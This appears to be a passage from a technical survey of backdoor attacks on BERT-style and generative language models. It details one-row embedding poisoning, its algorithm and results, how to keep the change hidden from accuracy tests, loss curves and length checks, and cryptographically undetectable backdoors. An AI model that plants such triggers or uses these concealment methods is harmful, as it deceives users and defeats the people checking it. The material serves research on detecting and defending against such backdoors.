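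Li and colleagues therefore attached one small classifier, F, to the output of every layer. If h_i is layer i's summary vector for a clean text and h_i′ is its summary vector for the same text with a trigger, they minimised

Σ_i [L_P(F(h_i′), target label) + L_FT(F(h_i), true label)].

The sum makes even the lowest layers react to the trigger. After fine-tuning on SST-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the usual rate, this attack succeeded on 56.5% of inputs, compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe, 12.0% for BadNet and 8.9% for an untampered model. When the researchers made predictions from each layer of the fine-tuned model, they found that the trigger's influence had faded only in the top few layers.

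The comparison leaves out the strongest earlier attack because Li and colleagues ran RIPPLe without embedding surgery, which they thought would make the comparison unfair. Their own model also lost three points of clean accuracy. Long texts remained difficult, with a single trigger succeeding 44.0% of the time in IMDb reviews, which average 230 words.

The same paper introduced triggers that require two tokens, such as "cf" and "bb", to appear in the same text. Kurita and colleagues had shown that a scan of the vocabulary can expose single-word triggers, so Li and colleagues trained the model to ignore each token by itself. A user would then have to search through combinations of tokens to find the trigger. The pair worked almost as well as a single trigger, with a success rate of 54.5% on SST-2.

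### Attacks that do not depend on the user's task

An attacker who poisons a model for sentiment classification has to guess that somebody will use it for that task. Three papers from 2021 describe attacks that don't require this guess, because they target the model's internal representation of a text instead of a label.

A user who builds a classifier on BERT usually adds a new layer that takes one output vector as input, BERT's summary of the whole text. The attacker can't know what this layer will be, but if the model produces the same vector for every text containing the trigger, any such layer will give all those texts the same label.

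Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, called their version of this attack NeuBA. They continued BERT's pretraining with an additional loss that pushed the output for any text containing one of six rare symbols, such as "⊗", towards a fixed vector assigned to that symbol. They then fine-tuned the model on SST-2 without further tampering. The most effective triggers made the model classify 100.0% of negative reviews as positive and 93.0% of positive reviews as negative. Its accuracy on clean text was 93.2%, compared with 93.6% for an untampered model.

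These figures are for the best trigger for each label, and the other triggers could be far weaker. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, tested the poisoned BERT that the NeuBA team had published. One trigger symbol succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the average over all six was 31.0%. Shen and colleagues' own attack averaged 78.3% with the same symbols.

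Their method uses two copies of BERT. One stays frozen as a reference. The other learns to match the reference on clean text and to output a chosen vector when a trigger is present. The attacker can't tell which label a vector will produce, so they planted several triggers with widely separated vectors. The simplest choice is a pair of triggers with vectors v and −v. If the user's layer is linear, with weights W and bias b, it scores them as Wv + b and −Wv + b, so they will usually produce opposite labels in a two-label task. With eight triggers, the attack could reach an average of 95% of the labels in a news dataset with four topics.

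Shen and colleagues measured attacks by how many copies of a trigger it takes to change a label, because one copy may not be enough in a long text. In Amazon reviews averaging 99 words, their attack needed an average of 1.30 copies and RIPPLES needed 2.35. On abusive tweets, the averages were 1.14 and 6.27. The gap on tweets is so wide because they had poisoned the RIPPLES models for sentiment, a different task. They also uploaded their backdoored models to Hugging Face, clearly labeled as backdoored, and the company confirmed that the threat was serious.

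The researchers then varied how the user fine-tuned the model. Training for 25 passes over the same 8,000 reviews weakened the triggers at first, but the effect soon levelled off. Using more reviews weakened the backdoor more. Most triggers began to fade at 128,000 reviews, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. Few users have that much labelled text, since most of the classification datasets they found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples.

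The two teams disagree about how much a trigger's rarity matters. Zhang and colleagues found that tokens which occurred in the fine-tuning data succeeded less than 20% of the time on Enron, much worse than tokens which did not occur there, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. However, Shen and colleagues used "the" as a working trigger, and it needed only 1.72 insertions even though it occurred 40,124 times in the user's data. The triggers that failed in their tests were words relevant to the task. "Great" needed 8.4 insertions and "bad" needed 14.8.

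The backdoor in Shen and colleagues' models was outside the embedding matrix, which may be part of the explanation. When they put a clean embedding matrix into the poisoned model, triggered texts still produced the attacker's vector almost exactly. The trigger had no effect in a clean model with the poisoned matrix. Replacing the embedding matrix with a trusted copy would therefore not remove this kind of backdoor, although it would undo embedding surgery.

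Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, aimed only to make the model fail. They inserted triggers into BERT's pretraining text and replaced the correct answers for the hidden words with random ones. A model trained on this text produces useless representations whenever the input contains a trigger. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 51.3% when the trigger was present, about the level of random guessing. On most of the ten tasks tested, the score on inputs without triggers fell by less than 1%. A variant that used antonyms as the false answers had no effect, probably because a word and its opposite fit the same sentences.

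### Persistence in models from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tested whether backdoors persist in generative models, with results ranging from complete loss to almost perfect survival. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors that made three small models refuse to answer when a trigger followed a film review, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. A plain trigger made of rare tokens still worked 70% of the time in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but only 4% of the time in Llama 3.2 1B. It never worked in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it had worked only 46% of the time before fine-tuning.

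Like RIPPLe, Cui and colleagues' own attack, P-Trojan, avoids conflict between the poisoning and clean gradients. Kurita and colleagues did this by adjusting the weights for a fixed trigger. P-Trojan first searches for a trigger of 3 to 15 tokens whose poisoning gradient already points in nearly the same direction as the clean one, then trains the backdoor in the ordinary way. These triggers still succeeded 100% of the time in all three models after fine-tuning on clean reviews. After more training on programming and mathematics, with some reviews mixed in to preserve the old skill, they succeeded 99% to 100% of the time.

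Without those reviews, P-Trojan's success rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81%. A user who tries to preserve a model's existing abilities may therefore preserve the backdoor too.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that a backdoor triggered by input length, rather than by a word, partly survived fine-tuning. When the input reached a certain length, the model revealed its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one built from a clean checkpoint.

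*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. The study poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then put them through a clean version of the usual later stages, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One design of poisoned text produced a backdoor that survived all of these stages in the 1.7 and 4 billion parameter models. A second design produced a much weaker backdoor. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the chat template it relied on. A user who tested the base checkpoint for the behaviour could have found almost nothing, and their own training would then have made the backdoor usable.

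How an attacker trains a backdoor therefore seems to matter a good deal. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from tests on software-engineering agents that went through clean fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

A defender can also design later training to remove backdoors. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B with triggers such as a city's name. Acting as a defender who did not know the trigger, they then trained in a second, harmless backdoor to try to overwrite the first. This erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the old trigger still worked, worked some of the time, or set off the new backdoor's response. Training the model out of the second backdoor then removed almost all the remaining originals.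 An attacker can make the first step less effective by planting several backdoors together. When a model had two to four, the defender's new backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

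## 2021: a backdoor in one row of the embedding matrix

Kurita and colleagues used embedding surgery to prepare a model for poison training, which then changed weights in every layer. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), from Peking University and Huawei, found that the trigger's row can carry the whole backdoor, provided the attacker computes its new values directly instead of averaging other words' rows. They replaced only that row in trained BERT classifiers. The row has 768 numbers, about 0.0007% of the model's roughly 110 million weights.

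The attacker has a trained classifier, such as a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, and can read and edit its weights before sharing it. They choose a target label and a rare trigger word.

### From the whole model to one row

Let θ stand for all the weights of the clean classifier and θ* for the attacker's version. Write x⊕t for the text x with the trigger t inserted, f for the label that the classifier gives, and y_T for the target label. In its general form, the attacker's problem is

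θ* = arg min { P[f(x⊕t; θ*) ≠ y_T] + λ L_clean(θ*, θ) }.

P is the share of texts from other classes that contain the trigger but do not get the target label, so it equals one minus the attack success rate. L_clean measures how much the altered model's outputs on ordinary texts differ from the original's, and λ sets the weight of that difference.

Earlier attackers needed clean examples of the user's task because of the L_clean term. If an attacker retrains the whole model without them, the classifier's accuracy falls and the user rejects it.

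Yang and colleagues split θ into the embedding matrix E and all the other weights, O. They freeze O and every row of E except e_t, the trigger's row. This row enters the calculation only when the text contains t. If no ordinary text contains t, changing e_t can't alter any ordinary output, and L_clean is exactly zero. The problem then reduces to

e_t* = arg max P[f(x⊕t; e_t, all other weights fixed) = y_T].

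The attacker now searches over 768 numbers instead of 110 million and no longer has to balance the backdoor against clean accuracy. But 768 numbers may not be enough. The trigger's row can influence the summary vector that determines the label, but so can all the other words in the text. The derivation doesn't show that the trigger will outweigh them, so this has to be tested by experiment.

### Computing the new row

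P counts whole texts, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The algorithm therefore minimises an ordinary training loss, which is low when the classifier gives the target label a high probability. It works as follows:

1. Record the length of the trigger's original row, n = ‖e_t‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
2. Draw a batch of texts and insert the trigger at random positions.
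3. Run the texts through the classifier and compute the loss against y_T.
4. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's row only, and update the row: e_t ← e_t − αg, where α is the learning rate.
5. Restore the original length: e_t ← e_t × n/‖e_t‖.
6. Go back to step 2 until training ends.

Suppose a row has only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), so its length is 1. With g = (−4, 2) and α = 0.05, step 4 moves the row to (0.8, 0.7), whose length is about 1.063. Step 5 divides both numbers by 1.063 and gives (0.753, 0.659). The row now points in a new direction but still has length 1.

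Yang and colleagues added the rescaling to hide the change from anyone who checks the row lengths. It also prevents the attacker from strengthening the trigger simply by making its vector longer.

In the experiments, the researchers used batches of 32 texts, a learning rate of 0.05, and the Adam optimiser instead of the plain gradient step shown above. That learning rate is 2,500 times the usual 0.00002 for fine-tuning BERT. Steps that large would ruin the model if they applied to every weight, but here they change only one row.

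### The variant without task data

An attacker may have no text that resembles the user's, particularly if the user works with medical or personal records. For this case, Yang and colleagues proposed "data-free" embedding poisoning, which runs the same algorithm on passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They built 20,000 passages, with 300 words per passage for attacks on sentiment classifiers and 100 for classifiers that compare two sentences. The passages don't need labels, because the attacker wants the same answer for all of them.

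The name is a slight exaggeration, because the attacker still needs text of some kind. The attacker also needs the finished classifier, because the gradient in step 4 has to pass back through all its layers.

Let S be the set of all finite sequences of words from the vocabulary, and let D ⊆ S be the user's dataset. The justification is the theorem that if f(x⊕t) = y_T for every x in S, then f(z⊕t) = y_T for every z in D.

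The proof takes one line, since every text in D is also in S. The premise is hard to verify because it covers every string of words of any length, including nonsense. BERT's vocabulary allows about 7 × 10^44 sequences of just ten tokens (30,522^10), so nobody could check them all. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that S is too big to sample adequately and train on a much smaller set of natural text instead.

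If an attacker tries the finished row on 3,000 new, randomly chosen Wikipedia passages and it works every time, a standard statistical rule puts the failure rate on such passages below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But the rule applies only to text drawn in the same way. Film reviews contain many more words of praise and blame, which work against the trigger, and testing on encyclopaedia articles cannot measure how strong that effect is.

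The premise is false for at least one of the models in the paper. The data-free attack on the IMDb classifier produced the target label for 98.61% of triggered reviews, and each of the remaining reviews is a member of S that contradicts the premise. This hardly matters to an attacker, who only needs the trigger to work on most of the texts they submit. The evidence that a row trained on Wikipedia works on film reviews therefore comes from the experiments, and the theorem adds little to it.

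### Results on trained classifiers

Yang and colleagues attacked BERT-base classifiers for five datasets. SST-2, IMDb and Amazon contain reviews labelled positive or negative. For QQP, the classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing. For QNLI, it decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. For each dataset, the researchers randomly chose one of Kurita and colleagues' five rare strings as the trigger and inserted one copy per 100 words of text.

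The comparison method, BadNet, retrains the whole model on poisoned text. Each table cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Classifier and its untampered accuracy | Attacker's text | Whole model retrained | One row changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 92.55 | SST-2 | 100 / 91.51 | 100 / 92.55 |
| SST-2, 92.55 | Wikipedia | 81.54 / 62.39 | 100 / 92.55 |
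| IMDb, 93.58 | IMDb | 99.14 / 88.56 | 99.24 / 93.57 |
| IMDb, 93.58 | Wikipedia | 98.90 / 50.08 | 98.61 / 93.57 |
| Amazon, 97.03 | Amazon | 100 / 96.42 | 100 / 97.00 |
| Amazon, 97.03 | Wikipedia | 21.98 / 89.25 | 99.94 / 97.00 |
| QNLI, 91.56 | QNLI | 100 / 90.08 | 100 / 91.56 |
| QNLI, 91.56 | Wikipedia | 99.98 / 52.70 | 100 / 91.56 |
| QQP, 91.41 | QQP | 100 / 89.96 | 100 / 91.38 |
| QQP, 91.41 | Wikipedia | 99.99 / 43.23 | 100 / 91.38 |

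When the attacker has the user's own data, both methods succeed almost every time, and the main difference is that changing the whole model lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 to 5 points. Without task data, the gap is much larger. On SST-2, retraining the whole model on Wikipedia text cut clean accuracy from 92.55% to 62.39%, while the one-row attack left it at 92.55% and succeeded on every triggered review.

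Some of BadNet's high success rates in the table are weak evidence that its trigger works. The retrained IMDb model has a success rate of 98.90%, but its clean accuracy is 50.08%, which is what a classifier would score by calling every review positive. Such a classifier gives the target label with or without the trigger.

The one-row attack lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points. On IMDb, accuracy fell by 0.01 points, or two or three of the 25,000 test reviews, probably ones that happen to contain the trigger's token.

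The researchers also tested an attacker who has data only for a related task. A row trained on IMDb or Amazon reviews succeeded on 100% of triggered SST-2 reviews. A row trained on QQP worked equally well against the QNLI classifier, and vice versa. Retraining the whole model on the other task's data reduced clean accuracy to 48.22% on QNLI and 26.97% on QQP. The two tasks use similar-looking pairs of texts but classify them differently, so the retraining overwrote what the classifier had learned.

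Members of the same laboratory repeated the attack a year later in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022). The attack again had a 100% success rate on SST-2, with and without task data. It also reached 100% on a dataset of abusive tweets, where the target label was "non-offensive". The data-free attack did less well on IMDb this time, at 91.33%. Clean accuracy on IMDb was 93.78%, compared with 93.79% for the untampered model.

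Chen and colleagues also measured where in BERT the altered row takes effect. At each layer, they compared the summary vectors of clean and triggered SST-2 reviews with those of a separate set of clean reviews. They computed how often a random clean review lay closer to that set than a random triggered one did. A result of 50% means the trigger has made no visible difference. After the first layer, the result was already 99.93% for a row trained on task data, but only 54.21% for a data-free row, which did not reach 99% until the sixth layer. The two rows had the same success rate, so a single row seems able to take over the classifier in more than one way.

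### Text length

The one-row attack had its lowest success rate, 73.11%, when the attacker trained the row on SST-2 and used it against the Amazon classifier. BadNet's rate was 98.50%. SST-2's training texts average 10 words and Amazon reviews 79, so a row trained to outweigh a few words had to outweigh many more. A row trained on IMDb reviews, which average 234 words, succeeded against the same Amazon classifier 99.98% of the time.

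The row trained on SST-2 did much better on IMDb (95.86%), where the reviews are even longer, so length can't be the full explanation. The number of triggers may explain the difference. At one trigger per 100 words, a typical IMDb review gets two or three and a typical Amazon review only one.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by training data-free rows on Wikipedia passages of 5 to 300 words. Five-word passages were enough for SST-2. On IMDb and Amazon, passages of fewer than 50 words gave poor results, and success rose above 90% with passages of more than 200 words.

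An attacker without task data can make the passages any length, which is an advantage. Against Amazon reviews, encyclopaedia text cut to 300 words gave a success rate of 99.94%, compared with 73.11% for genuine but short film reviews. Using text of the right length seems to matter more than matching the subject.

### After the user's fine-tuning

The results so far are for a classifier used as downloaded. Yang and colleagues also tested their attack after fine-tuning the classifier with three passes over clean data. They compared it with BadNet and with RIPPLES, Kurita and colleagues' combination of embedding surgery and a gradient penalty. The cells again give attack success rate and clean accuracy, both measured after fine-tuning.

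| Attacker's data, then user's data | BadNet | RIPPLES | One row changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, then SST-2 | 100 / 92.43 | 100 / 92.54 | 100 / 92.43 |
| IMDb, then SST-2 | 94.16 / 92.66 | 99.53 / 92.20 | 100 / 93.23 |
| IMDb, then IMDb | 98.59 / 93.77 | 98.11 / 88.69 | 98.84 / 93.47 |
| SST-2, then IMDb | 34.60 / 93.78 | 98.21 / 88.59 | 98.33 / 93.70 |

Untampered models had clean accuracies of 92.66% on SST-2 and 93.40% on IMDb. The one-row attack matched or beat RIPPLES in every case and avoided the loss of almost five points that RIPPLES caused on IMDb. Fine-tuning should barely change a rare trigger's row, and here the row kept working even though the other layers changed.

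Other researchers have confirmed most of this but not the last line of the table. In 2022, Cui, Yuan and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University, ran the one-row attack with their own software for *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. It succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker used IMDb and the user fine-tuned on SST-2. When the attacker used SST-2 and the user fine-tuned on IMDb, it succeeded only 20.18% of the time, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 98.33%. RIPPLES did slightly worse there, at 16.81%.

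Cui and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a larger dataset erases a backdoor planted with a smaller one. This explanation fits attacks that alter the whole model, but it is less convincing for attacks that alter a single embedding row, which the user's training should not change. Fine-tuning may instead have changed the surrounding layers too much for the row to work. Or the row, trained on sentences averaging 19 words, may have been too weak for reviews averaging 232 words even before fine-tuning. A test on IMDb reviews before fine-tuning would distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark does not include one. The attacker also used different amounts of data, with 6,920 training sentences in the benchmark and about 61,000 shorter texts in the original experiment.

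Chen and colleagues tested the data-free variant, which the 2021 fine-tuning tests had left out. They took classifiers trained on long reviews, altered one row of the embedding matrix using Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned the result on SST-2. The attack succeeded 98.94% of the time when the original classifier was trained on IMDb and 100% when it was trained on Yelp.

Fine-tuning on very little data has almost no effect on the backdoor. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned poisoned classifiers on 64 clean examples, and the one-row backdoor still succeeded at least 99.95% of the time on SST-2, IMDb and Amazon.

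The evidence is therefore strong when the attacker trains the row on long texts and the user's texts are short, but contradictory when the lengths are reversed. Yang and colleagues also do not report a test at the higher learning rate that had weakened RIPPLES, so it is unclear how well a backdoor in a single row would survive more aggressive fine-tuning.

### Five triggers in one model

An attacker can plant several backdoors without retraining anything else because each occupies its own row. Yang and colleagues showed this on SST-5, a dataset of film reviews labeled with five grades from very negative to very positive. They assigned a different trigger to each grade and altered five rows, or 3,840 numbers in total.

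Each trigger produced its own grade almost 100% of the time, with or without task data, so anyone who knows the triggers can choose the grade a review receives. Clean accuracy stayed at 54.59%, the same as the untampered model's. (Five grades are much harder to tell apart than two, so accuracy is lower.) Retraining the whole model lowered clean accuracy to 53.57% with task data and 51.45% without.

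The experiment also shows why the theorem's premise is too strong. Suppose adding "mn" to any text should produce one grade and adding "cf" should produce another. The classifier would have to give a text containing both words two different grades, so the premise can't be true of both triggers. An attacker avoids the conflict by using one trigger at a time.

### Models and triggers outside the experiments

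All these classifiers were versions of BERT-base that choose from a short list of labels. Yang and colleagues did not test generative models, where the attacker has to steer a long answer, but later researchers did. For example, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) overwrote one row to make four reasoning models keep generating text until they reached their output limit, in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*.

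The triggers were all rare, meaningless strings, and the method relies on their rarity. Altering the row for "film" would change the outputs for a large share of ordinary film reviews, so L_clean would no longer be zero and the attacker would again need clean data to limit the damage. But a reader or a filter can easily spot an odd string in the middle of a review. In a follow-up with the same lead author, *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained the rows of three everyday words together so that the backdoor responds only when all three appear.

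No one in these studies measured use of the attack outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues published their code and advised users to test a downloaded model by inserting rare words one at a time, but they do not report running this test on models already online. Their success rates measure what an altered row can do once it is in a model, so they cannot be used to estimate how many shared models contain one.

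## Why accuracy tests do not show the altered row

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, changing one row of the embedding matrix lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points. The loss is small because the altered classifier and the original give exactly the same output for almost every text in the test sets. This follows from how a model looks up its embeddings, regardless of how the attacker chose the new row.

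### Texts without the trigger

Let E be the original embedding matrix and E′ the altered one, which differs only in row t, the trigger's row. All other weights are the same in both models. Suppose a test text consists of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, none of which is t.

1. The original model looks up the rows E[x₁], …, E[xₙ], and the altered model looks up E′[x₁], …, E′[xₙ].
2. The two matrices agree in every row except t, so E′[xᵢ] = E[xᵢ] for every token in the text.
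3. Both models add the same position and segment vectors, so their first layers receive the same input.
4. The first layers have the same weights and the same input, so they produce the same output. This output is the input to the second layers, and the argument repeats up to the final label.

The two models therefore agree on the probability of every label as well as on the label itself. Accuracy, F1, average confidence and any other measure computed from the outputs must also agree. (Different hardware can change the last decimal places, but it does that to an untampered model too.)

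More accuracy testing doesn't help. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone altered a row, and then tests the model on a million texts without the trigger. The results would be the same with or without the alteration, so by Bayes' rule the chance is still 1 in 1,000. As Bulut (2026) notes in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, testing a model from the outside finds a backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger.

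### When the trigger turns up by chance

A large test set may contain the trigger by accident. If each word has a probability p of being the trigger, independently of the others, the chance of at least one occurrence in N words is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table applies this formula to Yang and colleagues' six test sets, with p set at one in a million. Each word count is the number of texts multiplied by their average length. The last two columns show the effect of the one-row attack on clean accuracy.

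| Test set | Texts | Words | Chance of at least one trigger | Accuracy lost (points) | Texts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| SST-5 | 2,000 | 38,000 | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| QNLI | 6,000 | 228,000 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| QQP | 40,000 | 880,000 | 59% | 0.03 | about 12 |
| IMDb | 25,000 | 5.7 million | 99.7% | 0.01 | 2 or 3 |
| Amazon | 400,000 | 31.2 million | over 99.9% | 0.03 | about 120 |

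Accuracy fell only on the three test sets with the most words, as one would expect if the losses came from texts that happened to contain the trigger. The loss also did not depend on how the attacker computed the row. Yang and colleagues trained four rows for the IMDb classifier, using IMDb, SST-2, Amazon and Wikipedia text, and clean accuracy was 93.57% with each. The four rows for the Amazon classifier all gave 97.00%, and the three for QQP all gave 91.38%. Chance occurrences of the trigger would explain this too, because any working row would push the same few texts to the target label.

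Chance occurrence is still the likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because Yang and colleagues do not report counting the triggers in their test sets. A rate of one per million also doesn't fit QQP, whose 880,000 words would then contain about one trigger, too few to account for 12 lost pairs. That loss would require at least 12 occurrences, or about 14 per million. Kurita and colleagues chose these strings because each appears fewer than 5,000 times in a corpus of books with roughly 800 million words, which is at most about 6 per million.

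The trigger for QQP may be more common in online questions than in novels. One of the five candidate triggers was "mb", and uncased BERT converts "MB", for megabytes, to the same token. Yang and colleagues don't say which trigger they used for QQP.

### How far the score can move

Take a test set with two equally common labels, on which the original model has accuracy a. Suppose k of its texts happen to contain the trigger, and the trigger always produces the target label. The original model gets about ka of these texts right. The altered model gets about k/2 right, namely those whose true label is the target label anyway. The expected loss is

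k(a − ½) texts.

On IMDb, the model's accuracy without the trigger is 93.58%. If the trigger appears once per million words, about 5.7 of the 25,000 test reviews should contain it. The expected loss is then 2.5 correctly classified reviews, or 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. This matches the published figure, but partly by luck, because the assumed rate of one per million was only a round number.

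A user cannot recognise such a loss from a score. Yang and colleagues trained two untampered IMDb classifiers for different parts of their study, and these scored 93.58% and 93.40%, a gap 18 times as large as the loss from the backdoor. Reading through the errors would not help much either, because the altered classifier mislabels about 1,600 IMDb reviews and the trigger causes only two or three of those errors.

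The trigger would have to occur about ten times per million words to lower accuracy on IMDb by a tenth of a point. An attacker can avoid even that drop by searching the standard test sets, which are public, for a token that never appears in them and using it as the trigger. Scores on those test sets will then be unchanged.

### Similarity and analogy tests for static vectors

Publishers of static word vectors usually test them on word similarity and analogies. A similarity test uses word pairs that people have rated for closeness in meaning. The tester computes the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors and checks how well the results follow the human ratings. WordSim-353 has 353 pairs and SimLex-999 has 999, so together they cover at most 2,704 different words. If the attacker changes the vector of any other word, both scores stay the same.

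The best-known analogy test, from the word2vec team, has 19,544 questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", but they recombine fewer than 600 word pairs. Even if the three tests shared no words, together they would cover fewer than 4,000. The Google News table has 3 million entries, so at least 99.8% of its rows appear in none of the tests.

Analogy tests are a partial exception, because an altered row can affect the score even if its word is not in the test. To answer the question about Oslo, the program computes Greece − Athens + Oslo and searches the table for the nearest vector. The altered row changes the score only if it is closer to that result than the correct answer, "Norway". An attacker who moved "cf" towards words of praise would have little effect on questions about capital cities, although the answers to a few questions about adjectives might change. Gensim's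 standard function for this test also searches only the first 300,000 entries by default. In the Google News table those are the most common words, so the search could easily exclude a rare trigger.

### Loss curves, model cards and leaderboards

Developers who fine-tune a model usually watch its loss curve, which shows the training loss at each step. If the trigger is absent from their data, the curve can't reveal the altered row. At the first step, the altered and original models produce the same outputs, so they have the same loss and gradients. The trigger's row gets no gradient because its token is absent, and all the other weights change by the same amounts in both models. The same argument applies to every later step. With the same random seed, the two runs therefore have identical loss curves, and the finished models still differ only in row t.

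Attackers have many unused rows to choose from. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *Vocabulary-level Memory Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, counted the embedding rows that common datasets never use. For a version of BERT with 28,996 tokens, SST-2 left 57.9% of the rows unused, or nearly 16,800. The much larger QQP dataset left 11.5% unused, and the tiny WNLI dataset left 94.3% unused. The share is even larger for multilingual models fine-tuned on English. XLM-V has a vocabulary of 901,629 tokens, and on average 96.3% of its rows were unused.

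Some tokens almost never occur. Williams and Aletras found nearly 200 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary that never appear in English Wikipedia, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". The vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 models has 99 tokens that its designers deliberately left unused, according to *To See the Unseen* (2026). For triggers like these, p is practically zero.

If the trigger occurs once in the training data, the training loss curve may show a small bump. If the altered model gives that text's correct label a probability of 0.1%, the text's loss is about 6.9, which adds roughly 0.2 to the average for a batch of 32. Loss already varies from batch to batch, so few developers would investigate.

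A leaderboard runs each model on a fixed set of benchmark questions and publishes the score, so it is another accuracy test and the proof applies to it too. Model cards are even weaker evidence. A card usually repeats scores that the publisher measured before release, and anyone who republishes the model can copy the card along with the weights. If that person also altered a row, the card describes a different file from the one the user downloads.

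### Where the proof stops

The proof requires the model to use row t only when token t is in the input. Many generative models don't meet this condition because they use the embedding matrix again at the output.

To choose the next token, a generative model computes a vector h from the text so far and gives each token j the score uⱼ · h, where uⱼ is the token's row in an output matrix. It then converts the scores into probabilities. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended using the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores, so that uⱼ is the token's ordinary embedding row. Sharing the matrix improved the models' predictions and saves space. In the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, each row has 1,152 numbers, so a separate output matrix would add about 302 million weights.

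If the input and output layers share a matrix, changing row t changes the score of token t at every position in every text. Suppose the original model continues "The film was" with "great" 40% of the time, and an attacker copies the row for "great" into the row for "cf". The two tokens now have the same score, so each has a probability of 0.4/1.4, or 29%. The altered model would write "The film was cf" often enough that anyone who used it for a few minutes would notice.

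A more careful attacker could look for a row that works as a trigger but keeps the output score of "cf" low. If the probability of "cf" rises from one in 100 million to one in a million, every other token's probability falls by about one part in a million, which is too small to show in any published test result after rounding. But a user with a reference copy could compare the two models' full output scores on a single ordinary sentence, and the score of "cf" would almost certainly differ.

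An attacker also has less freedom to alter a row when the model uses it for both input and output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that the output role mostly shapes a shared matrix, so its rows work better for prediction than as input to the model's first layer.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as models that share one matrix for input and output, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as models with separate ones. If the matrices are separate and the attacker changes only the input row, the proof also covers generated text, as long as the row's token appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The answer matters because a generative model uses each token it generates as input for the next.

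During pretraining, BERT uses the same embedding matrix to read its input and to predict masked words at its output. A classifier built on BERT discards that output stage and uses the matrix only at the input. A text-embedding model such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 does the same, so the proof holds for both.

Splitting words into pieces creates another exception. A word such as "embeddings" has no row of its own in BERT. If the attacker alters the row for one of its pieces, every other word that contains that piece changes too. The p in the earlier formula is then the piece's frequency, which may be far higher than the word's. A symbol missing from BERT's vocabulary is an even worse choice for the attacker, because BERT uses a single row for all unknown symbols.

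Finally, a common word makes a poor trigger. If it occurs once per thousand words, about 20% of IMDb reviews will contain it, since the average review has 229 words and 1 − 0.999^229 is 0.205. By the formula above, accuracy would fall by about nine points.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testers could choose inputs to search for a backdoor instead of taking them from a dataset. This is promising for a one-row backdoor because the trigger is one of 30,522 tokens and a program can try them all. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that other backdoors can defeat every such search.

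In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get the model to approve any application by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the requested amount.

The method relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company builds a signature checker into the model and treats each input as three parts: a message w, a single bit y for the answer it wants, and a space σ for a signature. If h is the original model, the backdoored model h̃ gives

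h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

A tester can see a difference between h̃ and h only by submitting a valid signature, which amounts to forging one. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor by querying the model. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the security parameter n, here the length of the signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption that most of modern cryptography also depends on.

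A simpler version of the construction replaces the signature with a secret pattern of n bits, which a random input matches with probability 2^−n. For n = 128, a tester would need about 3 × 10^38 random inputs on average to find a match, while a search for a one-row backdoor in BERT covers only 30,522 tokens. Unlike the signature version, the simpler one lets anyone who finds the pattern in the weights use the backdoor.

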